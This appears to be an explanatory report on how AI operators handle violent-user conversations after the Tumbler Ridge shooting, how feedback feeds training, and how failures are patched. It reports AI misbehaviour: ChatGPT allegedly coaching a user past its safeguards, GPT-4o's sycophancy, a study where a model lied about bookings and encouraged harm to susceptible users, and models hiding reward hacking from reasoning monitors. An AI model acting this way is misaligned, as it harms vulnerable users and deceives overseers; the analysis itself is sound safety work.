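In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). The newspaper reported that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the posts pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

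On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

Sixteen days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She wrote that reviewers had considered both a ban and a referral but had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for telling the police.

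More than seven months passed between the ban and the shooting, so a reviewer could have judged the danger real and still concluded, perhaps correctly, that no attack was imminent. A test that requires imminence suits a case where someone writes that he is driving to a school with a gun, but it works badly for a danger that develops slowly, because the operator may have banned the user and stopped reading by the time an attack is imminent.

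Van Rootselaar had also opened a second account. OpenAI's system for recognizing banned users who return missed her, and the company found the account only after her name became public. The ban therefore failed to keep her off ChatGPT, and it separated her later conversations from the record that had alarmed OpenAI's staff in June. A reviewer who came across the new account would have had to assess it without that record.

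OpenAI defended ChatGPT's part in these conversations in court papers that became public on December 7, 2026. The company said that ChatGPT had refused over 1,800 times and had suggested more than 500 times that she seek professional help. It also said that after a series of cautious answers in the fall of 2025, she complained about newer versions of ChatGPT and announced that she would use another company's model. According to OpenAI, her use of ChatGPT then fell by over 90%. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarizes these claims.

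The figures suggest that the model's training often worked. But OpenAI had banned the user's original account in June, so the fall exchanges must have taken place on her second account. If many of the 1,800 refusals also came from that account, OpenAI had a long series of warning signs from a user it had already banned and did not connect them to her.

The magazine Mother Jones, relying partly on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards, praised an ammunition device she had made and suggested improvements to it. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs in the related lawsuits of quoting her conversations selectively. The magazine's report could be accurate even if ChatGPT refused many of her requests, since a user who tries thousands of times may need only a few answers.

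### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already made its referral criteria more flexible "several months ago," with advice from experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer the case. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account today.

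OpenAI adopted the new criteria "several months" before late February, which was probably before the shooting. O'Leary did not mention whether anyone had applied them to earlier bans. If staff had done so before the shooting, they might have referred Van Rootselaar to police before it happened. Rereading recent bans for violence whenever the criteria change would take far less work than rereading all flagged conversations, and it would let an operator reconsider its most worrying cases.

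She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, referrals to local crisis services, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which automated systems flag possible violence. OpenAI's software found the account in June and people read it, so a lower threshold would have made no difference at that point. The new referral criteria and better detection of returning users address what went wrong much more directly.

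### Lawsuits and legislation

By September 2026, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 37 claims over the shooting, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the 30 newest suits on OpenAI's departure from mediation. The province also sued in October.

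The plaintiffs filed in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, because the witnesses and records are there and the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment and firearms rules (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It also tried to keep the chat logs sealed, but on December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected a blanket seal and allowed only narrow redactions, including of advice on making weapons.

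OpenAI's broader defence is that it had no legal duty to tell the police. It denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. In Florida, where a woman is suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company similarly says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

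Altman had written to the people of Tumbler Ridge in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. His apology is consistent with the company's position in court, since he could regret the failure even if the law did not require OpenAI to make a report.

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. It would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and require them to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence (The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026)). The bill as introduced did not require companies to report violent content to the police, although British Columbia had asked for this. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said a federal minister had told her that the government wanted guidelines on reporting instead (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma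 says* (2026)).

### The argument for a duty to warn

Supporters of a legal duty to warn can argue as follows:

1. The operator knows that a user is talking about violence.
2. Such talk predicts violence well enough to justify action.
3. A report would help the police prevent it.
4. The harm done by mistaken reports is smaller than the harm prevented.

If all four premises are true, an operator that stays silent is allowing people to die for no good reason.

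The usual comparison is with therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the patient. About two months later he killed her. Nobody had warned her or her family. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

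### What the operator knows

Therapists know who their patients are, have heard the threat themselves and can ask what the patient meant. An operator usually has a software-generated score and perhaps an email address. Al-Sibai, in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, asked how OpenAI would work out a user's precise location for the emergency services.

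OpenAI knew much more than this about Van Rootselaar in June 2025. People had read her posts and argued about them, but nobody at the company had connected the second account to her.

A legal duty to report cases to the police would have to specify when a company counts as knowing about a case. If the duty covered only what employees had read, a company could reduce its liability by employing fewer reviewers. If it covered everything software had flagged, companies would have to read far more private conversations or send the police flags that nobody had read. A workable rule could cover cases that reviewers have read and separately require a reasonable system of review, so that companies couldn't avoid liability by reviewing less.

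### Whether violent talk predicts violence

The reviewers in June disagreed about Van Rootselaar's posts, and they had to decide without the hindsight that makes the posts look like a clear warning. To judge how well such posts predict violence, we would need to know how many other accounts OpenAI banned that year for similar writing, and how many of their owners went on to hurt someone. If OpenAI banned thousands of these accounts and only one owner hurt anyone, the posts were a weak signal even though they came before a massacre.

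A therapist's duty partly avoids this problem because it is narrow. As OpenAI describes it, the duty requires a serious threat against a readily identifiable person. The Wall Street Journal's account of the June posts mentions scenarios but no named target, so the same duty might not have applied to Tumbler Ridge, the case that has done most to revive the argument. A duty broad enough to cover that case would also catch more people who are only writing fiction or venting anger.

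American law has a much simpler duty for child sexual abuse material. Online services must report any apparent examples they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. A reviewer who sees an illegal image has evidence of a crime already committed and doesn't have to predict one, as a reviewer reading about guns does. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the center in the first half of 2026.

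### Whether a report would help

Police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, according to The Wall Street Journal. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that authorities had also apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once.

This history can support either side. OpenAI might have told the police little they didn't suspect, and they had already used several of their powers without preventing the attack. But a report would have meant more to officers who knew about the guns than to officers who had never heard of her. They could have compared the chats with their own records, which OpenAI's reviewers could not see.​

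The hopeful reading deserves more weight than the pessimistic one, because a report would have taken OpenAI little effort and the police were well placed to judge it. However, nobody can show that a report would have saved the victims.

In *Tarasoff*, the psychologist told the police, but the woman still died. A report helps only if the people who receive it understand it and have the power and time to act. An operator with users all over the world also has to reach the right police force, so O'Leary's promise of direct contacts in Canada matters.

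A more recent referral did lead to action. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities accused him of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. The referral may have saved the child's life. But the man's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or he was responding to something it had written.

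### The harm of mistaken reports

The last three premises fit into one inequality. Reporting a group of similar users does more good than harm if

p × q × H > (1 − p) × C,

where p is the chance that a reported user would otherwise attack, q the chance that the report prevents the attack, H the harm of an attack, and C the average harm of reporting someone who would never have attacked.

Suppose that p is 1% and q is 10%. Police would then prevent one attack per 1,000 reports, and 990 of those reports would be about harmless people. Suppose also, very pessimistically, that one in 500 reports about harmless people led to a death, perhaps because a frightened person confronted armed officers. About two people would die, while preventing an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge would save eight. But if p were only 0.1%, preventing one attack would take 10,000 reports, and about 20 people would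 die as a result. Whether reporting saves lives overall therefore depends on how well reviewers choose whom to report.

Deaths are only part of the cost. Civil libertarians have several objections that the inequality leaves out or makes look smaller than they are.

OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent when police ask for a user's conversations, except in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI also normally notifies the user. But no judge reviews the evidence before OpenAI contacts the police on its own initiative. A legal duty to report would go further, because companies would be searching private conversations partly on the state's behalf. Canada's constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists this protection and freedom of expression among the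 rights that the bill engages, although the bill as introduced contained no duty to report to the police.

Another concern is that surveillance built for one purpose tends to be used for others. A system that reports planned shootings could later report drug use, illegal migration or political protest with little new engineering. ChatGPT's users also live under many different governments. Telling the police about a threat against an official may protect the official, but in some countries it may get a dissident tortured.

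The wrong people can suffer even when the purpose stays the same. Al-Sibai raised the possibility of swatting, in which someone poses as another person and makes threats so that armed police raid the victim's home. She also quoted a public defender who worried about confidentiality, because criminal defense lawyers often write about crimes. Many readers pointed out that police without training in de-escalation can make a mental health crisis worse. People whose dialect, language or illness makes them easy to misread are among the most exposed to these mistakes.

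People who have violent thoughts they don't want to act on may also keep quiet about them for fear of a police report, as suicidal users may for fear of review.

These objections rule out a duty to report whatever a classifier flags, but they are weaker against a duty limited to serious threats that a trained person has read in context and found credible. Staying silent in such a case can also hurt someone, and that person never agreed to bear the risk to protect the user's privacy. Even a narrow duty would need safeguards against overreporting, because an operator that can be sued for silence but not for a mistaken report has an incentive to report too much. Legislators could require operators to hand over both sides of the conversation, record their reasons and publish the outcomes of their referrals.

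The moral case for reporting the Tumbler Ridge posts is stronger than the legal one. Several employees had read the posts and thought the danger was real, and O'Leary has since written that the company would now make the report. As of early December 2026, the court had not decided whether the law required a report in June 2025.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to news reports on the Brazilian farmer's case and a cyberstalking case in Florida. As Rijo points out, it did not give a figure for any earlier quarter, name the countries involved, or say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. It also did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from.

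Without these details, the same number of referrals could reflect very different levels of performance. Suppose OpenAI referred 200 people that quarter. If 250 users were planning violence and 180 of them were referred, OpenAI would have found 72% of the dangerous users, and 90% of its referrals would have been correct. If 5,000 users were planning violence and only 10 of them were referred, it would have found 0.2% of the dangerous users, and 5% of its referrals would have been correct.

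A rise in later quarters would be equally hard to interpret. It could mean more violence, better detection, more users or looser criteria, and OpenAI has loosened its criteria. Arrests would also be an unreliable measure, since police can arrest an innocent person, and a helpful visit may end without an arrest.

The figure shows that referrals are no longer rare. Governments sent OpenAI 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026. The periods differ, but OpenAI now seems to contact the authorities about possible violence more often than they contact it about an emergency. The safety reports OpenAI has promised to publish every six months could supply some of the missing context.

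### Why self-harm is different

OpenAI treats a user who threatens suicide differently from one who threatens someone else. In August 2025 it relied on ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to help, and said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for the privacy of such conversations.

There are good reasons to treat threats to others differently from suicidal crises. A threat to another person endangers someone who has no say in whether the operator keeps quiet. In a suicidal crisis, the person in danger is also the one whose trust the operator would break by calling the police. Armed officers may frighten or harm that person, and others who hear of it may stop confiding in anyone. OpenAI's estimate also implies that more than a million users a week have suicidal conversations, and no police force could safely visit even a small fraction of them.

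But these are mainly reasons not to send the police, and they don't justify leaving everything to the model. A crisis counsellor or a relative can help without being armed, so alerting parents and trusted contacts makes more sense here than referring users to the police. These alerts still breach the user's privacy, but that is easier to defend for a teenager, or for an adult who chose the contact in advance, than for an adult who never agreed to it.

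The same person can be at risk of suicide and a danger to others. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI's explanation of its policy came amid coverage of a murder-suicide in Connecticut linked to ChatGPT. Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself, and by OpenAI's count ChatGPT had urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times. If an operator sends suicidal users to one team and violent users to another, each team may see only part of such a case. A reviewer who reads a conversation with a suicidal user should therefore also check whether the user has written about hurting anyone else.

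## How ratings and review decisions feed back into training

Operators can use a reviewer's decision for training after the case is closed. If the reviewer dismissed a threat because it came from a crime novel, the operator can use the conversation to teach a classifier to recognize harmless depictions of violence. Operators also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users and judgments from paid raters. People in the industry call all of this human feedback. But users, raters and reviewers answer different questions, and a developer who treats their answers as interchangeable can train a model to do harm.

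### Approval, preference and findings

A user's approval shows that they liked a reply when they received it. The operator gets this feedback for free, and users know things about their own lives that no outsider knows. But they may like a reply because it tells them what they hoped to hear.

Paid raters, who are strangers to the user, compare replies under written instructions and choose the one they judge better. The contractors in Cox's report do this work for OpenAI. They gain nothing from a reply that flatters the user, but they may still believe a mistake that is stated confidently.

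A reviewer's finding records whether someone broke a rule. It usually concerns what the user did, so it may not include any judgment of the chatbot's reply.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a conversation that shows how far these judgments can diverge. A user told ChatGPT about having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." A person in that state might well click thumbs-up. A rater told to consider the user's health would mark the reply down. A reviewer checking whether the user had broken any rules would find no violation. If a developer labeled the conversation "safe" for that reason and trained the model on it, the model would learn to repeat a dangerous answer.

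### Where each kind can go

Reviewers' findings are best suited to retraining a classifier, because the classifier has to predict the same judgment the reviewer made. Dismissed flags are as useful as confirmed ones, since they are harmless conversations that the current classifier wrongly flagged. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a poor substitute because people often click thumbs-down on a refusal, even a correct one.

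Approval and preference usually go into the model's next training run, where they help determine which replies score well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the score combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In its simplest form, the combination is a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

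where each r is one signal's score for the response and each w is the importance the developer gives that signal.

Developers can't train the model directly on a reviewer's finding. If a reviewer finds that a user was planning a fraud, the developer still doesn't know what the model should have replied. Someone has to write a better reply or score the one the model gave.

Only a person can change the written policy. The most useful evidence for deciding how to change it is a case on which careful reviewers disagreed, such as the superhero story that the Kenyan labeller asked OpenAI about. A thousand thumbs-down ratings might show that users dislike a rule, but they can't determine exactly what the rule should prohibit.

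The operator can also save any conversation with a confirmed failure as a test for later models. That conversation then has to stay out of the training data, because a model trained on the test can pass it without improving at anything else.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI regularly updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to make it more helpful and improve its personality. For the April update, OpenAI's engineers made many versions with slightly different training. They picked a handful that scored well on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried those on a small number of users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a version that staff called HH stood out. Four employees told them that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

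HH included several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI later concluded that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Giving users' approval more weight in training can push a model toward flattery even if the main signal still favors honesty as strongly as before. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' approval scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has 10% of the total weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. If approval has 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

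OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the users who tried HH seemed to like it. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and usage. The model had been trained to earn thumbs-up ratings, so good ratings were weak evidence that it had improved. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

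Expert testers, who talked to each new model in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks," were less comfortable, and some said HH felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts can be accurate if the discussion never became a formal test result. In that case, OpenAI's staff had correctly identified the fault, but the company gave their diagnosis little weight in its launch process.

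OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because the numbers were favorable and users had responded well. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. One mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, and the model replied that the idea had potential. Others reported more serious responses, including praise for stopping medication and, allegedly, support for a plan to commit terrorism. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

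ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days' exposure affected many people. The rollback did not end the problem. It restored a version from late March, and Altman described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because the March version had improved at mathematics, science and coding. Allan Brooks's three weeks of delusion came in May, after the rollback.

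OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial for users who volunteered to give direct feedback, and said it would announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

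These responses were sensible, but they depend on the company's willingness to act on them. At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged an independent check. GPT-5, released the following month, was less validating, and outside experts found it safer. However, the pressure that had favored HH was still there in October, when the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

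### When only some users reward flattery

GPT-4o flattered nearly everyone, so many people noticed. An earlier experiment suggests that training on approval can also produce a fault that most users would never see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, to win approval from simulated users.

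The researchers had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write 128,000 opening situations of four kinds. Some simulated users treated the chatbot as a therapist, some asked it to book tickets, some wanted advice about trying something harmful, and some asked political questions. Language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the good and bad ratings, had it talk to more users, and repeated the cycle until approval stopped rising. Each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges.

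Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. For example, when the booking software failed, users tended to give the chatbot a bad rating if it admitted the failure, so it learned to say it had booked the ticket or to suggest the trip might be a bad idea anyway. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use if the user seemed to want that.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers made most of them independent-minded users who gave harmful encouragement bad ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged the harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

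It may seem surprising that the other 98% didn't protect them. The average approval the model receives is

A = 0.98 × A(independent users) + 0.02 × A(susceptible users).

The model can answer each group differently, so it can raise the second term without lowering the first. If it had to give everyone the same answer, the first term would decide which answer was best. A smaller susceptible group gives the model fewer chances to find the harmful strategy during training, but doesn't make the strategy less rewarding.

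Williams and colleagues also found that standard benchmarks could miss the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the data often helped. In the booking task, though, the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead of learning to lie.

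The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real products. But the researchers consider such ratings plausible for at least a small minority of users, and the main mechanism requires only that some users reward bad answers and that the model can distinguish them from other users. A chatbot that stores information about its users has better clues than the short descriptions in the experiment. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model generally has no information about the person who will rate its reply, though it can still learn tricks that work on raters in general.

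### What reviewers never see

Training on reviewers' findings avoids relying on users to judge responses that flatter them. But reviewers mostly see already flagged conversations, so their decisions cover an unrepresentative sample of what goes wrong.

Suppose a service has 10,000 harmful conversations in a month. In 8,000 of them a user makes an explicit threat, and the classifier catches 90% of those. In the other 2,000 a user slowly loses touch with reality, and the classifier catches only 5%. Reviewers then confirm 7,200 of the threats and 100 of the slower cases. Threats outnumber the slower cases 72 to one in the reviewers' files, although the true ratio is four to one.

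If the operator retrains the classifier on these files, the classifier might catch 95% of the explicit threats but still only 5% of the slow declines. Reviewers would see 400 more harmful conversations than before, which is partial progress, but the service would still miss 1,900 of the 2,000 slow declines. Using the files to train the chatbot has the same problem, because it would further train it on the harms that detection already finds.

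In spring 2025 OpenAI's investigators weren't searching for psychological distress, so the company could not have used their cases to train a classifier to detect it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company later measured the problem by analyzing a statistical sample of conversations. A random sample avoids selection bias because a conversation's chance of inclusion doesn't depend on whether anything flagged it.

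Random samples work well for fairly common harms. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07%, a sample of 10,000 users would include about seven with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Rarer harms require far more reading. In the invented service, 2,700 harmful conversations go unflagged in the first month. If the service has 100 million conversations and reviewers read one in every thousand of the unflagged ones, they will read about 100,000 to find roughly three that are harmful. Software could do most of that reading, but the reviewers would then depend on what the software can recognize.

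Review decisions can also reinforce a classifier's mistakes. Automation bias can lead reviewers to confirm flags they should have dismissed. Retraining on those decisions makes the classifier more confident when it flags similar conversations, which gives the next reviewer more reason to trust it. Hiding scores from reviewers at first therefore protects the training data too.

### Training against a monitor

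A developer can also make a model's behavior look better through training that removes evidence of its bad behavior. The clearest recent example comes from monitoring models' written reasoning.

Models trained on automatically scored tasks sometimes find ways to score well without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. A programming model might alter a test so that faulty code passes. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, observes that checking for such tricks by hand won't scale as models' work grows more complex. Reading the model's reasoning is a promising alternative because it has often included explicit plans to cheat.

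In October 2026 Google reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached a model's reasoning in a small training run. During training, the model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often its reasoning used terms related to hacking, fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

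If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the beginning there were 1,260 at the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest.

The penalty could make the model stop taking shortcuts or only stop mentioning them. A shortcut still earned a good score on the task, so a model that took it silently kept the reward and avoided the penalty. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. This was one small run that was not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

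The same mistake is possible in ordinary moderation. Suppose an operator has a classifier that detects replies encouraging self-harm, and it trains its chatbot to avoid whatever the classifier flags. The chatbot may learn to stop encouraging self-harm, or it may learn to encourage it in words the classifier doesn't recognize. The number of flags falls either way, so the operator needs other evidence to tell which has happened. Google could tell because its researchers also examined the solutions.

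A model's reasoning can also become misleading when nobody penalizes that reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers added a common penalty that discourages a model from drifting far from its original behavior. The model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the task. Williams and colleagues found that their trained models nearly always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good, although the training involved no written reasoning.

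This kind of monitoring will probably become less reliable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training with reward signals) and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Britain's AI Security Institute tested unreleased models and similarly concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

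### Using the feedback anyway

An operator that never trained on anything it learned from live use would avoid all these problems, but it would keep releasing models with faults it already knew about. Paid raters can't anticipate everything hundreds of millions of people will ask, and a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users made the fault in the GPT-4o update obvious within two days, after the company's tests had missed it.

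User ratings are safer as a way to find problems than as a reward. An operator can use a burst of thumbs-down to choose which conversations a trained person should read, and then train the model on that person's judgment. The model is then rewarded less for pleasing a susceptible user, because the user's click no longer decides the reward. This costs more than training on the clicks directly, and like any sample of flagged conversations, it misses harmful answers that users are delighted with and don't complain about. Reviewers would therefore need to read some of the most highly rated conversations too.

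The timing of a rating also matters. The simulated traveler who gave the chatbot a good rating for a false booking would have rated it lower after discovering the problem at the airport. Asking a sample of users days later whether the advice helped would catch some of these cases, though fewer people would reply.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers consider how their decisions will affect their ability to monitor a model's reasoning. It describes such monitoring as imperfect but worth investing in alongside other methods. One way to follow this advice is to train against some monitors and keep others only for checking. If training cuts flags from the first group by 90% and flags from the second by 85%, the flagged behavior has probably declined. If the second group's flags fall by only 10%, the model has probably learned to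 avoid detection by the first group.

The comparison is informative only if the monitors rely on different evidence. Two classifiers that learned from the same reviewers' decisions are likely to miss the same things, so the reserved monitors should include something like a check of the finished work, a probe of the model's internal activity, or a person reading a random sample. Developers also have to be careful how often they consult the reserved monitors. If they train twenty versions of a model and release the one those monitors flag least, they may have picked the version that evades them best.

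## How discovered failures are patched, and what patches miss

A patch is any change an operator makes after release to stop a known failure, from adding one sentence of instructions to withdrawing a whole model. Retraining a model takes weeks, which is too slow when a chatbot is already giving dangerous answers, so operators also make quicker, shallower repairs.

### Kinds of patch

The quickest patch is usually a new line in the system prompt. An operator can write it in minutes, and every new conversation then begins with it. OpenAI did this the same day it recognized GPT-4o's flattery, before it restored the previous version. The new line doesn't change the model's weights, and its influence may fade as a conversation gets longer.

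Blocking a term is just as quick and more predictable, because software rejects any message that contains it, however the model would have replied. This works for text with a fixed form, such as the web address of a known scam, but badly for ideas. The filter misses misspellings and also rejects messages from victims who quote the term to ask for advice.

A retrained classifier can, in principle, recognize a type of request however someone words it, but collecting new examples and retraining takes days or weeks. Models that read a written policy shorten this process. For example, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced safety policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

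Further training is a more thorough patch because it changes the model's own replies. But it is slower and harder to limit to the failure, and it usually leaves the underlying capability intact.

Withdrawing a feature or a model is the only patch that works even when nobody understands the cause of the failure. But everyone loses the feature, including people who had no trouble with it, and returning to an older model brings back that model's faults.

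An operator may patch a failure in stages, with a new line in the prompt tonight, a new classifier next month and further training for the next model. If the prompt line stops the complaints, the staff who would have worked on the classifier and the training may move on to something else.

### From a report to a fix

A mother might tell an operator that its chatbot gave her daughter a dangerously strict diet after the girl said she needed it for a part in a school play. The complaint first has to reach someone who can act on it. Allan Brooks's complaint to OpenAI did not get past the support team, which gave him general advice.

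Many failures go unreported because the user wanted the answer, as when someone deliberately gets past a safeguard. A bug bounty gives such people a reason to report what they find. The operator pays outsiders who discover a way around its safeguards, usually on condition that they keep it secret until it is fixed. Anthropic, for example, offered rewards of up to $15,000 in a test of its prototype classifiers. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) recommend bounties as a way to learn of jailbreaks early. They add that monitoring works best if most people who discover jailbreaks mean well and use much the same methods as those who don't.

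The operator decides which failures qualify, so a program that pays for weapons jailbreaks will receive few reports of failures involving strict diets. OpenAI also bans unsolicited safety testing, so someone who finds a jailbreak outside an approved program may have to admit to breaking the rules to report it.

After receiving a report, staff try to reproduce the failure. They need the same model version, system prompt and full conversation, since any of these may have contributed. Even then, a chatbot can answer differently each time, because it chooses its tokens partly at random. If the dangerous diet appears in 15% of attempts, there is a one in five chance that ten attempts will all look fine (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20), and a hurried employee might then close the case.

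The operator also has to rate the failure's severity, which depends on how much harm one bad answer can do, how many users are likely to get one, how much skill is needed to trigger the failure, and whether anyone can undo the damage. The diet failure would rate high because a child can trigger it by accident. A severe rating might justify switching off diet plans for teenagers the same day, while a mild fault can wait for the next training run.

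Before releasing a fix, staff run a regression test, which checks that the failure is gone and nothing else broke. They repeat the original conversation, try versions that replace the school play with a film role or a wrestling match, and rerun a large set of ordinary requests. If none of n independent attempts fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, so 300 clean attempts are compatible with a failure rate of 1%. If teenagers ask a million such questions a week, up to 10,000 of the answers could still contain a dangerous diet.

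The last step is disclosure. The mother should hear what happened to her report, and anyone else who received the diet may need a warning. Other operators may have the same fault in their models. But a detailed account of a jailbreak helps people use it on models that are still vulnerable, which is a reason to delay publication or leave out the method.

### Why a model is harder to mend than a program

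A programmer can fix a faulty tax calculation by correcting the line that is wrong, and the same income will then produce the right tax every time. A language model has no single line to correct for the dangerous diet, because the answer comes from billions of weights that also produce safe recipes and sensible advice about sport. A patch makes the system treat certain examples differently, and the operator has to hope that the change extends to the right similar cases.

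If a patch is too narrow, the failure returns when the request is about a film instead of a school play, while a patch that is too broad may make the chatbot refuse to help a healthy family plan its meals.

Outsiders can sometimes catch these problems by testing a product before and after a change. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August 2026. Some protections held, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. Others failed, and some were worse after the launch. Testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, but no alert arrived. The comparison can't show whether the new mode caused the changes, because the underlying model may have changed too, though this would matter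 little to a parent who relied on the mode.

### Grok and the reach of one instruction

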